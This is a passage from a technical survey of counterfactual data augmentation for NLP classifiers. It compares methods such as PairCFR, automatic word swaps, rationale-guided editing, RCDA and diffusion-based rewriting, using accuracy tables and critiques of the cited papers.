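| Originals and revisions | 82.0 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
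| With gradient penalty | 83.8 | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| With penalty on random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

The MNLI column is for models trained on sentence pairs, and the others are for models trained on reviews. On reviews, the penalty added 0.8 to 2.5 points to the gain from the revisions, and random pairs made most of the results much worse, so the true pairing clearly mattered. On MNLI, the revisions alone lowered accuracy, and the penalty more than made up the loss. But random pairs recovered nearly as much, so the true pairing can explain only about one point.

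The penalty also does not address the problem that Joshi and He identified. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the penalty shifts weight toward the features that editors changed and does not encourage weight on robust features that no editor changed.

Qiu and colleagues designed PairCFR to deal with that problem. They begin by showing why the usual training loss, cross-entropy, neglects unedited text. Suppose that an original has label 1 and features $(x_r, x_c)$, where $x_r$ is the part that an editor changes and $x_c$ the part that stays. The revision has label 0 and features $(c_r, x_c)$. A simple classifier computes

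$$\sigma(w_r x_r + w_c x_c) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(w_r c_r + w_c x_c)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The loss is low when the first value is near 1 and the second near 0. Since $w_c x_c$ is the same in both, only $w_r$ can separate them. If both weights start at zero, the original and the revision push $w_c$ in opposite directions by equal amounts, and it does not move at all.

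PairCFR therefore adds a contrastive loss, which compares texts with one another. It rewards the model for giving texts with the same label similar internal representations and texts with different labels dissimilar ones. For a text $i$, another text $p$ with the same label, and all texts $n$ in the batch with a different label, the loss is

$$L_{CL} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s_{in}/\tau}}$$

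averaged over all choices of $p$. Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of two representations, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss separates them. PairCFR puts each original in the same batch as its revisions, so a text's own counterfactual partner is always among the texts $n$. The others in that group differ from it in far more than the edited words, which gives the model a reason to use the rest of the text. The total loss is a weighted average of the contrastive loss and cross-entropy.

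The method performed best on average with all four models that Qiu and colleagues tried. The table shows average accuracy on outside data for three of them. Sentence-BERT is a variant of BERT designed for comparing sentences. The "contrastive, unedited" column shows results for the better of two earlier methods that add a contrastive loss without counterfactual edits. All the methods used the same number of training texts.

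| Task and model | Unedited | Contrastive, unedited | Pairs, usual loss | Pairs, gradient penalty | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.1 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| Sentiment, Sentence-BERT | 84.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| NLI, BERT | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| NLI, RoBERTa | 64.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
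| NLI, Sentence-BERT | 50.9 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 53.3 |

With the usual loss, edited sentence pairs did about as well as unedited ones, consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings. PairCFR raised the average over unedited data by 2.1 to 3.2 points on NLI and by 1.8 to 2.7 on sentiment. On sentiment, though, much of the gain came from contrastive training rather than the edits. RoBERTa gained 2.4 points from a contrastive loss on unedited reviews, and the edited pairs with PairCFR added only 0.4.

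The results for individual tests confirm the negation problem. On the negation test, RoBERTa scored 52.5% after training on unedited pairs, 45.8% after training on edited pairs with the usual loss function, and 55.2% with PairCFR. BERT's score fell from 41.0% to 35.4% with the usual loss function, and PairCFR brought it back only to 39.2%. On a test for word overlap, however, the edited pairs raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 61.8% to 64.8% even with the usual loss function, so the overlap bias that Joshi and He had counted in the data did not cause the expected drop in accuracy.

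Qiu and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately. With BERT on NLI, keeping partners in the same batch added 0.8 points to the average, the contrastive loss added 1.5, and both together added 2.9. Larger batches helped only up to a point, perhaps because a text's partner counts for less among many other texts. Leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive loss raised the average from 53.9% to 55.6%. Neutral pairs have little in common except the lack of a clear relation between premise and hypothesis, so pulling their representations together may teach the model nothing useful.

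### Larger models and newer uses, 2025 and 2026

All these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and PairCFR's largest was the base version of Google's T5. Researchers have since switched to larger models for the editing, but the classifiers they train are often the same small ones. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to write counterfactuals in six languages, and used these examples to train multilingual BERT. The effects on accuracy and robustness were mixed, which they attribute partly to flaws in the edits.

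Counterfactual pairs are also used to train reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favor the better ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method in which a language model improves a rejected answer, or worsens a preferred one, in a single respect such as accuracy. The edit may accidentally change other things, such as the answer's length, and the reward model could then learn to prefer longer answers. To counter this, the method also pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model learns to ignore the differences between them. The 2019 method has no such tie examples and relies on editors to leave spurious features alone.

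*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) applies the idea to language models that judge whether an answer meets a criterion. One model writes a version of the answer that should receive the opposite verdict. Another model compares the two versions twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the method keeps the pair only if both comparisons agree with the original label. The judge then trains on both orders of each accepted pair. Because each training example contains both versions, the data preserves the pairing that gradient supervision and PairCFR had to build into the loss.

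## Replacing words chosen by statistics, from 2020

Crowd workers needed about five minutes to reverse the sentiment of a film review by hand. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) presents a program that does this by identifying which words to change and then replacing them with their antonyms. Later methods also choose text and then replace it, but they changed how one or both steps work.

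### Choosing words by their closest opposite match

Wang and Culotta first fit a logistic regression to the original texts, which gives each word a positive or negative weight. Words with large weights become candidates. In reviews of Kindle books, "free" is a candidate with a weight of −1.41, because it appears often in negative reviews. In the sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", the classifier therefore treats both "free" and "boring" as signs of a negative review.

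To tell such words apart, the program looks for texts that are nearly the same but have opposite labels. It takes a text $d$ containing a candidate $t$, removes $t$, and compares the remainder $d[\hat{t}]$ with texts of the other label from which it has removed some other candidate $t^*$:

$$d' = \arg\max_{d^*}\ \mathrm{sim}\left(d[\hat{t}],\ d^*[\hat{t}^*]\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between BERT's representations of the two remainders. The program repeats this for every text containing $t$ and keeps the word if the highest similarity is above 0.95.

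For "boring", the ideal match would be a positive review with "interesting" in the same place. The data doesn't have to contain that exact sentence, because one good match is enough, and "This was a boring book" matches "This was an amazing book" at 0.977. Removing "free" leaves a sentence that still expresses boredom, so a positive review is unlikely to match it. But the test could fail if a negative review contained the plain sentence "This was a free book", which would closely match "This was a great book" from a positive review.

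The program then looks up antonyms with PyDictionary, a software package, and accepts only those whose weight has the opposite sign. "Boring" has a weight of −2.592 and "interesting" 0.734, so the program allows that swap. If a word has no suitable antonym, the program tries the antonyms of its synonyms. It replaces every selected word and reverses the label, which gives "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me", labeled positive.

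"Free" appears once under each label in this pair. Training on the original and edited texts together moved its weight closer to zero, from −1.41 to −0.919. The weight would move closer still if every text containing "free" had an edited counterpart, but the program can edit only texts that contain a selected word.

The original film review classifier gave "good" a weight of 0.231 and "movie" a weight of −0.236. The two nearly canceled out in "Really good movie", and the classifier labeled the sentence negative. After training on the edited reviews, the weights were 0.714 and 0.028, and it labeled the sentence positive.

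Two students marked the words that actually determine a label, and agreed on 96% of them. They judged that the program had selected correctly in 27 of 32 cases for film reviews and 19 of 23 for Kindle reviews. But it missed most of the words that determine a label, since the students found between 65 and 80 among the candidates in each dataset and more than 260 in the whole vocabulary.

### The cost on ordinary text

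Wang and Culotta used three datasets: the 1,707 original training reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had drawn from IMDb, about 8,200 single sentences from those reviews, and 10,000 sentences from Kindle reviews. They gave each sentence the label of its review, and this label was correct for 484 of the 500 sentences they checked. For the edited test texts, they used the human revisions from 2019 for film reviews and edited 500 Kindle sentences themselves. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the original test texts and then on the edited ones.

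| Source of the added training texts | Film reviews | Film review sentences | Kindle sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 / 61.5 | 71.1 / 60.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| Swaps of words chosen by the program | 74.2 / 74.4 | 68.5 / 66.0 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
| Swaps of words people chose from the candidates | 76.0 / 81.8 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 88.2 / 66.2 |
| Swaps of words people chose from the whole vocabulary | 77.3 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
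| Human edits | 81.8 / 86.9 | 70.5 / 76.2 | |

Models trained without any edited texts were 10 to 37 points less accurate on the edited tests than on the originals. The paper's abstract reports a recovery of 12 to 25 points, but this required people to choose the words from the whole vocabulary. The fully automatic version recovered 12.9, 5.5 and 11.0 points on the edited tests, and lost 7.4, 2.6 and 2.2 points on the originals.

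Wang and Culotta attribute the loss to the classifier no longer relying on spurious features, which still help on original tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because human edits produced larger gains on edited texts and hardly changed accuracy on the originals. Mislabeled edits are a likely cause of the rest. The opinion in a long review is spread over many words, so a program that recognizes only 32 opinion words may leave most of the opinion intact while reversing the label.

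The augmented training sets were also larger than the originals. When the researchers cut them to the original size, the automatic version scored 64.8% on original film reviews and 71.3% on edited ones. At that size, it had lost 16.8 points on the first test and gained only 9.8 on the second. The paper describes the effect of this control as less than 4 points, but its tables show a drop of 9.4 for this test.

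The paper's introduction states that about 50 words chosen by people work about as well as 1,700 human edits, but a later section puts the number of words at about 100. In the table, accuracy on edited film reviews is 5.1 points lower with 65 words than with human edits, and 1.2 points lower with 282 words. Marking a few hundred words is still far less work than rewriting 1,700 reviews. On Kindle sentences, however, the longest list lowered accuracy on the original test by 13.6 points.

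### Filling the gap with a language model

A dictionary doesn't account for the sentence a word appears in. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) instead use a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words. They also choose words separately for each sentence, whereas Wang and Culotta's program makes one list for the whole dataset.

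Their candidates are the words in a sentence that a sentiment dictionary lists under the sentence's own label. The program ranks them by how much the classifier relies on them:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(s) - f(s_{\setminus w})}{f(s)}\right]$$

Here $f(s)$ is the classifier's output for sentence $s$, and $s_{\setminus w}$ is the sentence with $w$ masked. The score averages over sampled variations of the surrounding text, so it depends less on one exact wording. For example, if masking "best" cuts the output from 0.9 to 0.45, the word's score is 0.5. The method is hierarchical because $w$ can also be a phrase that starts with a negation, such as "not satisfy you".

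The program makes two versions of each review. In one, it deletes the highest-ranked word or phrase from each sentence. In the other, it masks each sentiment word in turn, uses the language model to generate 100 replacements, and inserts the highest-scoring one that the dictionary lists under the opposite sentiment. This turns "badly directed, badly acted and boring" into "well directed, well acted and entertaining".

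A filter then removes edits that stray too far from the original, using MoverScore, a measure of similarity in meaning from machine translation research. The human revisions of 2019 averaged 0.74 on this measure and none scored below 0.55, so Yang and colleagues discard anything lower. BERT scored 87.9% on Yelp reviews when trained with edits above the threshold, 84.3% when trained only on originals, and 79.0% when trained with edits below the threshold.

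One step works against the purpose of the method by removing words that the classifier should learn to ignore. In an example from the paper, the program correctly turns "The film is pretty bad, and her performance is overacted" into a favorable sentence, but the classifier still predicts "negative". The program finds that "her" is influencing the prediction, replaces it with "their", and continues making such swaps until the prediction flips, even though the gold label has already changed. *UNMASK* (2026), which has GPT-4o remove spurious patterns while keeping the label, forbids this kind of substitution. Under its prompt, swapping in a near-synonym "does not count as removal".

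Yang and colleagues compared their edits with the human revisions, using equal numbers of each. The table gives accuracy on the original film reviews, then on the revised ones.

| Classifier | Originals only | With human edits | With automatic edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 83.7 / 87.3 | 84.8 / 86.1 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 82.2 / 88.5 |
| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 88.5 / 95.1 | 90.6 / 92.2 |
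| BERT-large | 91.2 / 93.0 | 91.0 / 95.3 | 91.8 / 94.1 |
| XLNet-large | 95.3 / 93.9 | 93.9 / 96.9 | 94.9 / 95.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.4 / 93.0 | 93.6 / 96.7 | 94.1 / 94.3 |

The automatic edits did better than the human ones on every original test and worse on every revised one. But the models in the "originals only" column were trained on 1,700 reviews, and those in the other two columns on 3,400 texts. Kaushik and colleagues had already reached 85.1% with the SVM and 90.2% with BERT by training on 3,400 unedited reviews, so on original reviews the automatic edits helped about as much as adding more unedited reviews. On revised reviews they helped small models a lot and large ones very little, with RoBERTa-large gaining 1.3 points.

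On reviews and posts from other sources, BERT did slightly better with automatic edits than with human ones: 84.7% against 83.3% on Amazon, 83.8% against 82.8% on Twitter, and 87.9% against 86.6% on Yelp. The SVM did better with them only on Twitter. The paper's claim that its methods "consistently outperform" human labeling is too strong, but matching human edits in so little time is a considerable result. The program takes about 3.4 seconds per review, or roughly 1.6 hours for the training set. Crowd workers would have needed about 140 hours at five minutes per review.

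### When the wrong passage is edited

Almost any word of praise is evidence about a film review's label, because the label covers the whole text. Identifying the relevant words is harder when the label rates only one aspect of a product. Reviewers on the website RateBeer score a beer's smell and taste separately, but the two scores tend to be correlated, so a classifier meant to predict smell ratings may rely on sentences about taste. "Fantastic" is then a spurious feature when it describes the taste, which a sentiment dictionary cannot detect.

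*Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2021) uses a rationale model to choose which text to edit. The model consists of a selector that picks out a passage, called the rationale, and a classifier that receives only that passage. Training them together pushes the selector toward the text that carries the most information about the label. Masked language models, one for each class, then replace the passage with text that fits the opposite label, and a new selector is trained on the originals and the edits.

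This approach can fail because the selector, which chooses where to edit, may have learned the same shortcut that the edits are supposed to remove. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analyze this problem using a short review with a positive smell rating: "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." A program that should reverse the smell rating can produce several results.

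| Sentence replaced | Inserted sentence | Result, labeled negative for smell |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | about smell | "It smells terrible. It tastes fantastic." |
| Taste | about taste | "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible." |
| Taste | about smell | "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." |

The first edit is correct. In the second, "smells great" appears under both labels while the taste sentence changes with the label, so the pair teaches the classifier to judge smell by taste. The third contradicts itself, but Plyler and Chi show that it does less damage than the second, because it adds some correct evidence about smell and removes the evidence about taste.

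Let $\alpha$ be the share of edits that replace the wrong sentence and $\beta$ the share that insert a sentence about the right aspect. After the edits, the probability of the label given the smell text is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid \text{smell}) = (1-s)\,P(y) + s\,P(y \mid \text{smell}), \qquad s = \frac{1 - \alpha + \beta}{2}$$

For taste, $s$ and $1-s$ are swapped. Perfect editing gives $s = 1$, which preserves all the information in the smell text and reduces taste to chance. Suppose that smell text originally predicts the label with probability 0.9 and taste text with probability 0.85, that the labels are balanced, and that 27% of edits replace the wrong sentence. If 73% of the insertions are about smell, the probabilities become 0.79 for smell and 0.59 for taste, a much wider gap than before. If none of the insertions are about smell, they become 0.65 and 0.72, so taste predicts the label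 better.

This helps explain why the 2021 method worked at all. Its original analysis assumed the worst kind of error, and under that assumption its selectors made too many mistakes for the edits to help.

It also suggests repeating the process, since a selector improved by training on the edits can make better edits in the next round. Plyler and Chi show that in a simplified model the error rate falls with each round if it starts below a threshold. If it starts above the threshold, it rises, and the process removes the information about the right aspect and settles on the wrong one. If $\beta = 1 - \alpha$, as they assume, and data are plentiful, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.53 in this example.

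Their program replaces the selected sentence with an existing sentence selected from another review with the opposite label. It draws only on the 10% of selected sentences that the classifier labeled correctly with the most confidence, so the inserted sentence is more likely to be about the right aspect even when the replaced one was not. The table gives the percentage of selected sentences that human annotators had also marked, averaged over three runs.

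| Aspect | No edits | One round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| Beer: smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 |
| Beer: palatability | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 |
| Hotel: location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| Hotel: service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 |

The process took at most five rounds. The gains for smell and location are large and fairly consistent across runs, but the results for palatability and cleanliness had standard deviations of 17 to 21 points, so those averages mean little. On restaurant reviews written by a language model, the selector settled on sentences about food in two of the three runs and on another aspect in the third, which is the kind of failure the theory predicts. Plyler and Chi measured whether the selector finds the right sentences, but not whether the resulting classifier does better on data from other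 sources.

### Where word swaps fail

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) checked 50 edited film review sentences from each of several methods, without knowing which method had produced them or what label it intended. They found that 28% of Wang and Culotta's edits and 24% of Yang and colleagues' had the intended sentiment and made sense. Howard and colleagues were testing a competing method, which reached 46% at best. The comparison also puts Yang and colleagues at a disadvantage because their program edits whole reviews, and a single sentence from a successfully reversed review may have changed very little.

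Some of the failures show what a word list misses.

| Method | Original | Edit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Culotta | "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" | "Unfortunately" becomes "Fortunately" | The praise comes later, in "I can't wait to buy it" |
| Wang and Culotta | "how racism was bad" | "bad" becomes "best" | "Bad" described racism, not the film |
| Wang and Culotta | "the joke is dead before it's delivered" | "joke" becomes "well" | The new word is not an antonym, and the complaint remains |
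| Yang and colleagues | "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game" | deletes "worst" | No opinion remains |

Negation causes several problems. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a review begins by saying that some films "should not be remade", that this is one of them, and that it is "not a bad film" in itself. Their program deletes both negations. The edited review approves of the remake but calls the film bad, so the two deletions shift its sentiment in opposite directions. Replacing the adjective and keeping the negation can work, as when "never getting boring" becomes "never getting interesting". But a classifier that ignores word order is then trained on a negative text containing "interesting" and a positive one containing "boring", which is the opposite of what it should learn.

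A sarcastic sentence may contain no sentiment word to replace. Yang and colleagues give the example "Watch this only if someone has a gun to your head ... maybe." A person could reverse its sentiment by changing "only" to "even" and dropping "maybe", but no dictionary lists "only" and "even" as antonyms, and neither word expresses an opinion.

Other evidence has no antonym, such as the rating of 3 out of 10 in the sports-movie review from 2019. Even where an antonym exists, it may not fit. PyDictionary's suggestions for "fantastic" included "inferior", and Wang and Culotta's program turned "terrible dialogue" into "pleasant dialogue". Later researchers trained a program to choose among antonyms by rewarding successful edits, but this helps only if the list contains one that fits.

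Howard and colleagues also measured perplexity (lower is more fluent). It averaged 65.6 for Wang and Culotta's edits, 29.1 for Yang and colleagues' and 19.3 for human edits. Filling gaps with a language model evidently made the edits much more fluent, but it did not solve the problem of reaching the intended label. When Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the sentences, neither method clearly improved its performance on outside data.

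| Added edits | Revised film reviews | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Wang and Culotta | 94.0 | 77.1 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 92.0 | 76.4 | 94.2 | 90.0 |
| Human | 97.3 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |

The human set contained more than three times as many edits as either automatic set, because the programs could edit only some of the sentences. But even with equal numbers of edits, the human edits did better than those from either automatic method on all four tests.

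More recent work still uses statistics to identify words but doesn't swap them directly. *CoBA* (2025) identifies suspect words by majority vote among several models. It represents the text as semantic triples, changes the triples, and has a large language model write a new text from them.

### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so no list of words determines it. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) illustrates this with the hypothesis "A man is outside walking." Changing "man" to "woman" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction if the premise is that a man is walking down the street, but leaves the pair neutral if the premise is that a person is walking down the street.

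They get around this by discarding one of the two sentences and copying the other. Every sentence entails itself, so the relation between the two copies is known, and replacing a noun in the hypothesis has a predictable effect. They find the replacements in WordNet, a database of English words linked by meaning.

| Replacement in the hypothesis | Example, if the premise is about a musician rehearsing | New label |
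|---|---|---|
| Synonym or broader term | "person" | entailment |
| Narrower term | "guitarist" | neutral |
| Antonym or another term of the same kind | "cowboy" | contradiction |

Broader and narrower terms have the opposite effects in the premise. The rules are imperfect. A musician can also be a cowboy, so the last label is doubtful. Negation also reverses the logic, so "No dog is barking" does not entail "No animal is barking". The method changes only nouns and produces pairs of nearly identical sentences, unlike most real pairs.

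Yang, Hwang and So combined these swaps with sentences from a trained generator and with a contrastive loss. BERT's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.5% on the revised-premise pairs from 2019, and from 52.1% to 60.1% on one part of MNLI. They did not test the word swaps separately, so the generator may account for much of the gain. The 47.5% on revised premises is still far below the 64.6% that Kaushik and colleagues obtained by training BERT on human edits.

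## Training a generator on feedback from classifiers, from 2021

Wang and Culotta's program swaps words by fixed rules, so a bad edit has no effect on later edits. In *Reinforced Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Dual Sentiment Classification*, Chen, Xia and Yu (2021) instead trained the editing program, using the scores that two sentiment classifiers gave its edits. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards.

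### Proposing reversed sentences

In the method, RCDA for short, a generator goes through a sentence word by word. It replaces adjectives, adverbs and verbs with antonyms from WordNet, or with synonyms if they have no antonym. It replaces nouns with synonyms and leaves words such as "a" and "and" unchanged. An LSTM network assigns each possible replacement a probability, and the generator draws one at random for each position. The paper's example is the positive sentence "a good and funny story".

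| Word | Possible replacements and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| good | bad 0.4, stale 0.3, displeasing 0.3 |
| funny | boring 0.5, dull 0.3, serious 0.2 |
| story | tale 0.6, fiction 0.2, narration 0.2 |

These lists allow 27 different sentences. The probability of "a bad and boring tale" is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, and that of "a stale and boring narration" is 0.03. All 27 receive the label "negative". Chen and colleagues drew 32 sentences for each original. They trained the generator on at most three replacements per word because longer lists brought in rare words and lowered accuracy.

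Replacing nouns with synonyms partly works against the purpose of CAD, because a neutral word such as "story" doesn't appear under the opposite label if the generator turns it into "tale".

### Rewards from two predictors

One classifier, the original predictor, learns from the original sentences and their human labels and then stays fixed. Another, the reversed predictor, learns from the generated sentences and their reversed labels, and its training continues as the generator changes. For a sentence $\bar{x}$ generated from an original with label $s$, the reward is

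$$r(\bar{x}) = (1-\alpha)\,\bigl(s - p_{ori}(s \mid \bar{x})\bigr) + \alpha\, p_{ant}(\bar{s} \mid \bar{x})$$

Here $p_{ori}$ is the probability that the original predictor gives the old label, $p_{ant}$ is the probability that the reversed predictor gives the new label $\bar{s}$, and the standalone $s$ counts as 1. The reward is therefore high when $p_{ori}$ is low and $p_{ant}$ is high. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0, because the reversed predictor is useless before training, and rises to 1 as that predictor improves.

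Suppose that $\alpha$ has reached 0.5 and the generator has proposed two sentences.

| Sentence | $p_{ori}$ (old label) | $p_{ant}$ (new label) | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 | −0.20 |

Both rewards are positive, so training on them directly would encourage both sentences. Chen and colleagues subtract the average reward of all the sentences generated from the same original, here 0.65. Training then makes A more likely and B less likely.

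The paper prints the training loss as

$$L = -\log r'(\bar{x})\,P_G(\bar{x} \mid x)$$

where $r'$ is the reward minus the average and $P_G$ is the probability that the generator produces the sentence. This can't be right as written, because $r'$ is −0.20 for sentence B and a negative number has no logarithm. The formula also fails for sentence A. If the logarithm covers the whole product, the size of the reward has no influence on how the generator changes. If it covers only $r'$, the loss is $1.61\,P_G$, and reducing it would make the better sentence less likely.

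Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *LexicalAT*, give the standard rule for a similar generator, known as the policy gradient. It corresponds to the loss

$$L = -r'(\bar{x})\,\log P_G(\bar{x} \mid x)$$

which has the intended effect on both sentences. Chen and colleagues' program presumably uses this version, since their trained generator did better than one that picked words at random.

### Combining the predictors at test time

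Most augmentation methods don't use the generator after training, but RCDA also uses it to classify new sentences. The generator reverses each sentence, the original predictor labels the original, and the reversed predictor labels the reversed version. RCDA then flips the second label, so "positive" for the reversed version counts as "negative" for the original. According to the paper, RCDA uses the original predictor's label if that predictor's confidence is above either a fixed threshold or the reversed predictor's confidence. Otherwise, it uses the flipped label.

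This can help with rare words. In one example, the original predictor labeled "a trashy, exploitative, thoroughly unpleasant experience" positive with a probability of 0.74, because its negative words were rare in the training data. The generator turned it into "a valuable, generative, thoroughly pleasant inexperience", which is unnatural English but contains common words of praise. The reversed predictor gave this new text a very high probability of being positive, so the combined prediction for the original text was correctly negative.

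For tasks with two labels, the threshold was 0.8 with LSTMs and 0.52 with BERT. Two of the paper's three examples don't fit the rule at either threshold. In one of them, the reversed predictor overrules an original predictor with a confidence of 0.95. A simpler rule, always using the more confident predictor, would fit all three. Which rule was used matters for BERT because the more likely of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.52, the reversed predictor could decide only the few cases in which BERT was almost evenly split.

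### Accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested RCDA on four datasets. SST-2 and RT contain sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. SST-5 has five grades of sentiment, and Yelp has star ratings from 1 to 5. They compared RCDA with two baselines, the same classifiers without augmentation and Wang and Culotta's word swaps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Method | SST-2 | SST-5 | RT | Yelp |
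|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no augmentation | 80.28 | 39.97 | 76.03 | 61.79 |
| | RCDA | 82.97 | 42.35 | 78.87 | 62.44 |
| | Wang and Culotta | 76.00 | 32.03 | 71.80 | 60.53 |
| BERT-base | no augmentation | 91.52 | 53.66 | 87.14 | 66.17 |
| | RCDA | 91.98 | 54.02 | 88.23 | 66.57 |
| | Wang and Culotta | 89.51 | 52.76 | 85.30 | 65.54 |
| BERT-large | no augmentation | 92.86 | 55.25 | 88.33 | 66.93 |
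| | RCDA | 93.30 | 55.62 | 89.07 | 67.41 |
| | Wang and Culotta | 93.02 | 53.24 | 87.69 | 66.17 |

RCDA raised the LSTM's accuracy by 2.4 to 2.8 points on the three film review datasets and by 0.65 on Yelp. For the BERT models, the gain was under half a point on every dataset except RT. Chen and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant, but some are very small. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so BERT-base's gain of 0.46 points means it classified about eight more sentences correctly.

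Wang and Culotta's swaps lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, consistent with the losses they had reported on unedited text. Unlike their method, RCDA keeps the original and edited texts apart, so a badly reversed sentence never enters the original predictor's training data.

Part of RCDA's gain comes from having two predictors rather than from the rewards. When the generator picked replacements at random, the LSTM still reached 81.76% on SST-2, which gave it a little over half of the full gain. Learning from rewards added 0.4 to 2.2 points across the four datasets for the LSTM and 0.2 to 1.0 for BERT-base.

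The reversed predictor's accuracy also suggests that the edits lose information. On SST-2, a BERT-base model that saw only the reversed sentences predicted the sentiment of the originals with 81.32% accuracy, about ten points lower than BERT-base achieved from the originals themselves. An LSTM given the reversed sentences reached 80.72%. BERT's advantage, which is large on ordinary text, was almost gone, probably because replacing most of the content words independently destroys context that BERT can use but a simpler network can't.

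All four tests use text from the same source as the training data, so they can't show whether RCDA makes a classifier more reliable on text from other sources. LexicalAT's edits are meant to leave the label unchanged, yet it did nearly as well as RCDA with BERT-large on SST-2 (93.03%) and slightly better on Yelp. Gains of this size therefore don't require reversed labels.

The only direct evidence on spurious features comes from a separate experiment. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on SST-2 with and without the reversed sentences and compared the weights of four neutral words.

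| Word | Originals only | With reversed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| book | −0.37 | −0.15 |
| movie | −0.25 | −0.02 |

All four weights moved closer to zero, as intended, but they would have done so even if the edits had failed. Copying every sentence unchanged and giving the copy the opposite label would bring the weight of every word to zero, even "terrible". A useful test has to show that opinion words keep their weight while neutral words lose theirs. Wang and Culotta had shown this for at least one opinion word, "good", whose weight rose.

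### Diffusion in place of word swaps

Word-by-word replacement often produces clumsy text. In *Diffusion based Counterfactual Augmentation for Dual Sentiment Classification*, Xin, Yuan and Li (2024) use the swapped sentence only as a draft and generate the final version with a diffusion model. A program represents each word as a list of numbers and adds a little random noise in each of 2,000 steps, and the model learns to reverse these steps. After the model has removed the noise, the program rounds each list to the nearest word.

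Xin and colleagues join the original sentence to the draft and add noise only to the draft, so the model learns to reconstruct a reversed sentence while the original remains intact beside it. The training loss has two further parts. One is RCDA's reward, printed with the same faulty logarithm. The other is a contrastive loss on the sentences' internal representations,

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert f(g) - f(a)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(g) - f(o)\rVert^2 + \epsilon\bigr)$$

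where $g$ is the draft, $a$ the generated sentence and $o$ the original. It is zero once the draft is closer to the generated sentence than to the original by a margin of $\epsilon$.

The paper's two sample edits read better than word swaps but also change more. A review of the film *Reign of Fire* calls its dragons "the real stars". Word swapping turned the title into "sovereignty of firing" and the dragons into "unreal stars". The diffusion model turned the dragons into "the fake roles of the fire", which is slightly more natural but loses the title. An editor should leave a film's title alone, because it doesn't affect whether the review is favorable. Xin and colleagues measured how varied the generated sentences were, but not how close they were to the originals.

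The new generator improved on RCDA's accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.71 points. The gain for BERT-base on SST-2 was 0.28 points, or about five sentences. The paper's table shows it as 1.08 points because it lists RCDA's score as 91.18%, while Chen and colleagues reported 91.98%. With the same model and dataset, the reversed predictor alone reached 82.13%, compared with 81.32% for RCDA's, so the more fluent sentences still lose much of what BERT could use in the originals.

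### Preferences between a model's own edits

Large language models can write fluent edits, so training can focus on which edits they choose. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write several edits of the same text. They score the edits and train the model to prefer the best over the worst. They mainly aim to explain the model's decisions, for which an edit only needs to flip the prediction, but they also test the edits as training data.

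The model first writes ten edits aimed at a chosen new label. A program then adds up three scores for each edit:

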